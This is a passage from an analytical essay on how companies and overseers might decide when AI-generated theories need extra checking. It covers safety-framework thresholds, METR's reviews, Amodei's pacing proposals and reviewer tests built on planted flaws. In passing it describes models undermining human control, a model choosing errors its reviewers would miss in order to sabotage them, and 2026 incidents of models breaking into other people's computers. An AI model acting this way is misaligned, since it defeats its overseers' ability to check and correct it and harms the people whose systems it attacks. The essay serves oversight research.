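
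Anthropic is now concentrating on tools like these. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the company's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work and now favours research that should help with safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. One reason for Anthropic's shift is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that read their internal activity, but Lindsey's team doesn't think these tools are reliable enough to be the main defence.

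This practical decision is also a loss for people overseeing an AI that proposes theories, because a complete account of how a network works might have let them test the theory about motives directly. The remaining tools can show that an AI doubts its theory or knows of an exception it hasn't mentioned. But even if the AI is sincere, they can't show that its theory is true. Kepler, for example, sincerely but wrongly believed that the five regular solids fitted between the planets' orbits.

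### How one conference responded

Theoretical computer scientists already face a version of this problem. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, has changed its rules for 2027 because AI makes it easy to solve important open problems without understanding them. Its 99-member programme committee voted for the changes after intense debate, and STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes them as experiments.

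Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, so that people take responsibility for their work and don't submit unfinished drafts. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they say how. Unusually, every paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. An AI may help with the slides but can't give the talk. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits.

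Submissions to STOC rose despite the limit. The conference had about 800 in each of the previous two years, expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, and publicly lists 1,665. If every paper had three reviews and the committee wrote them all, each member would have about 50 to write instead of 24. Outside reviewers write some of the reviews, but they come from the same community as the authors, and many of them have their own papers to defend.

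The video requirement is clever because it makes the authors do some of the checking. Someone who can explain why a proof works has probably understood it, and reviewers can judge a talk faster than a long paper. But an author could memorise an explanation that an AI wrote, and reviewers can't ask questions during a recording. The rule would also have been hard on Galois, who explained a great idea badly. A conference can accept that drawback, since a rejected author can try elsewhere. STOC still requires the paper to include every claim and proof, so the talk supplements the technical check.

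An AI company could adapt the rule. Before relying on an AI's theory about safety, it could require an employee to explain the theory to sceptical colleagues, answer their questions without the AI's help, and predict the result of an experiment nobody has run. If no one could do this, the company would know it was taking the theory on trust.

### Triggers in the companies' safety frameworks

Such precautions take time, so overseers need to decide when to require them. The large AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which abilities call for stricter safeguards. These abilities mostly involve helping with weapons or cyberattacks, or speeding up AI research.

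The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has a "High" level for a model that helps each of the company's researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. Its "Critical" level includes a model that makes it possible to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework has levels for speeding up AI research and for automating it. It also discusses models that reason well enough about their own situation to undermine human control. Of these criteria, this one comes closest to directly measuring whether oversight still works.

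The current version, which Anthropic (2026) brought into force in July, includes a threshold for AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes this threshold as the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress in capabilities. Anthropic's experience shows that even a numerical threshold is hard to apply. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the company had passed that factor, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

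METR later examined the evidence in more detail. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate as roughly twice the earlier pace, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. That range includes both a company well short of the threshold and one far past it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

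On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build, not the ones it had. A day earlier it had said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already met the threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. If they had, the declaration came nearly four months late, which at twice the old pace amounts to almost eight months of progress.

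### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants some safeguards to apply whether or not a model has a particular ability. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside the companies. The government could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable.

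Amodei also proposes a speed limit that would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. He opposes a general pause. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by six weeks and will apply a 14-day waiting period as an experiment.

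The waiting period has a practical advantage over a threshold based on research speed, because it starts with every large improvement and nobody has to show that a new kind of ability has arrived. Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Postponing the training run would by itself delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks it should be longer. He would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research than rely on capability thresholds.

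Ninety days is long enough to swap the stages of training in small models, or to have a dozen people try to explain a theory to their colleagues, but much too short for a theory that takes years to test. A company could satisfy every one of Amodei's principles and still base its safety argument on an explanation that nobody but the AI had properly understood, unless the evaluators asked about it. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) does quote Amodei as saying that complying with the law shouldn't protect a company from liability if it fails to take reasonable care. But liability works badly for disasters too large for anyone to pay for.

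### A trigger based on explanation

If creating explanations is a threshold for alignment, the obvious trigger is the first AI that can do it. Evaluators have parts of a test for this ability. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated for quality. For Mythos 5.1, it added a task in which the model does open-ended research and writes a report. METR had noticed in an earlier evaluation that Mythos 5 chose poorly which measures of success and information to focus on. Evaluators could also add discoveries withheld from the model's training, as Epoch AI did with SDPO.

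Testing a model on arguments that people have rated shows how well it agrees with them about arguments they already understand. Their ratings are least reliable for theories they couldn't have produced. For example, a panel of referees in Galois's time would have given his work a low score.

A trigger that counts only confirmed theories will fire late, because each theory must first go through the whole verification loop. Counting promising candidates instead will set it off constantly. Suppose that one in 1,000 of an AI's proposed theories is a real advance, and that a panel recognises 90 per cent of the real advances and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the others. Out of 10,000 theories, the panel would accept 9 of the 10 real advances and about 500 of the others. Fewer than 2 per cent of the alarms would be genuine, so the company would soon start ignoring them.

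People also disagree about what should follow an alarm. Deutsch would treat the same evidence as a reason to end supervision and grant the AI rights, so people would have to agree on the alarm's purpose before they could agree on its threshold. This kind of alarm would also have missed the worst incidents of 2026, in which models broke into other people's computers using methods that required no new theory.

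### How hard the work is to check

Overseers could instead base their precautions on how well they can check each piece of work. A new theorem beyond any living mathematician might need little extra oversight if it comes with a proof in Lean, while a two-page memo on why the next model will be safe might need a great deal, even if it is easy to read. Carlsmith's categories give a rough order, which a company can refine by asking how soon evidence will arrive and whether anyone could reverse a wrong decision.

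People's ability to check theories is easier to measure than a model's ability to generate them. Suppose a company takes 200 research reports by its newest model and plants a serious flaw in 100 of them, such as an experiment that doesn't test what it claims to. If reviewers find only 70 of the flaws, but found 90 in the same test of the previous model's reports, they have become less able to check the work, and the difference is too large to put down to chance. With only ten planted flaws, a fall from nine to seven could easily be chance. The company could decide in advance that if reviewers find fewer than, say, 80 per cent of the flaws, it will bring in a second team, allow more time, or take no action on the work until an experiment has confirmed it.

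A test like this would detect both gradual and sudden declines, whether the cause was a new kind of mind, a flood of ordinary papers or tired reviewers. It would detect a decline late only if the company ran it rarely, and each new model is an obvious occasion to run it.

The main weakness of testing reviewers with planted flaws is that people can plant only the flaws they can think of. A mistake that depends on a concept the reviewers lack won't be in the sample, so the test will overestimate their ability, and by more as models get further ahead. An AI could help by inventing subtler flaws, but somebody would then have to confirm that they were flaws. The test also measures honest mistakes better than sabotage, because a model trying to mislead its reviewers would choose errors they were likely to miss. A company would still need triggers like Google DeepMind's for models able to undermine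 the people checking them.

Strict rules about checking would most slow down conceptual work on alignment, because it is hard to check. They would let work that raises a score go ahead, including much of the research that makes models more capable. If only safety researchers had to wait for evidence, a company could end up with better models and no better idea of how to control them. The company could prevent this by also delaying the next training run whenever its safety depends on a theory that nobody has managed to check.
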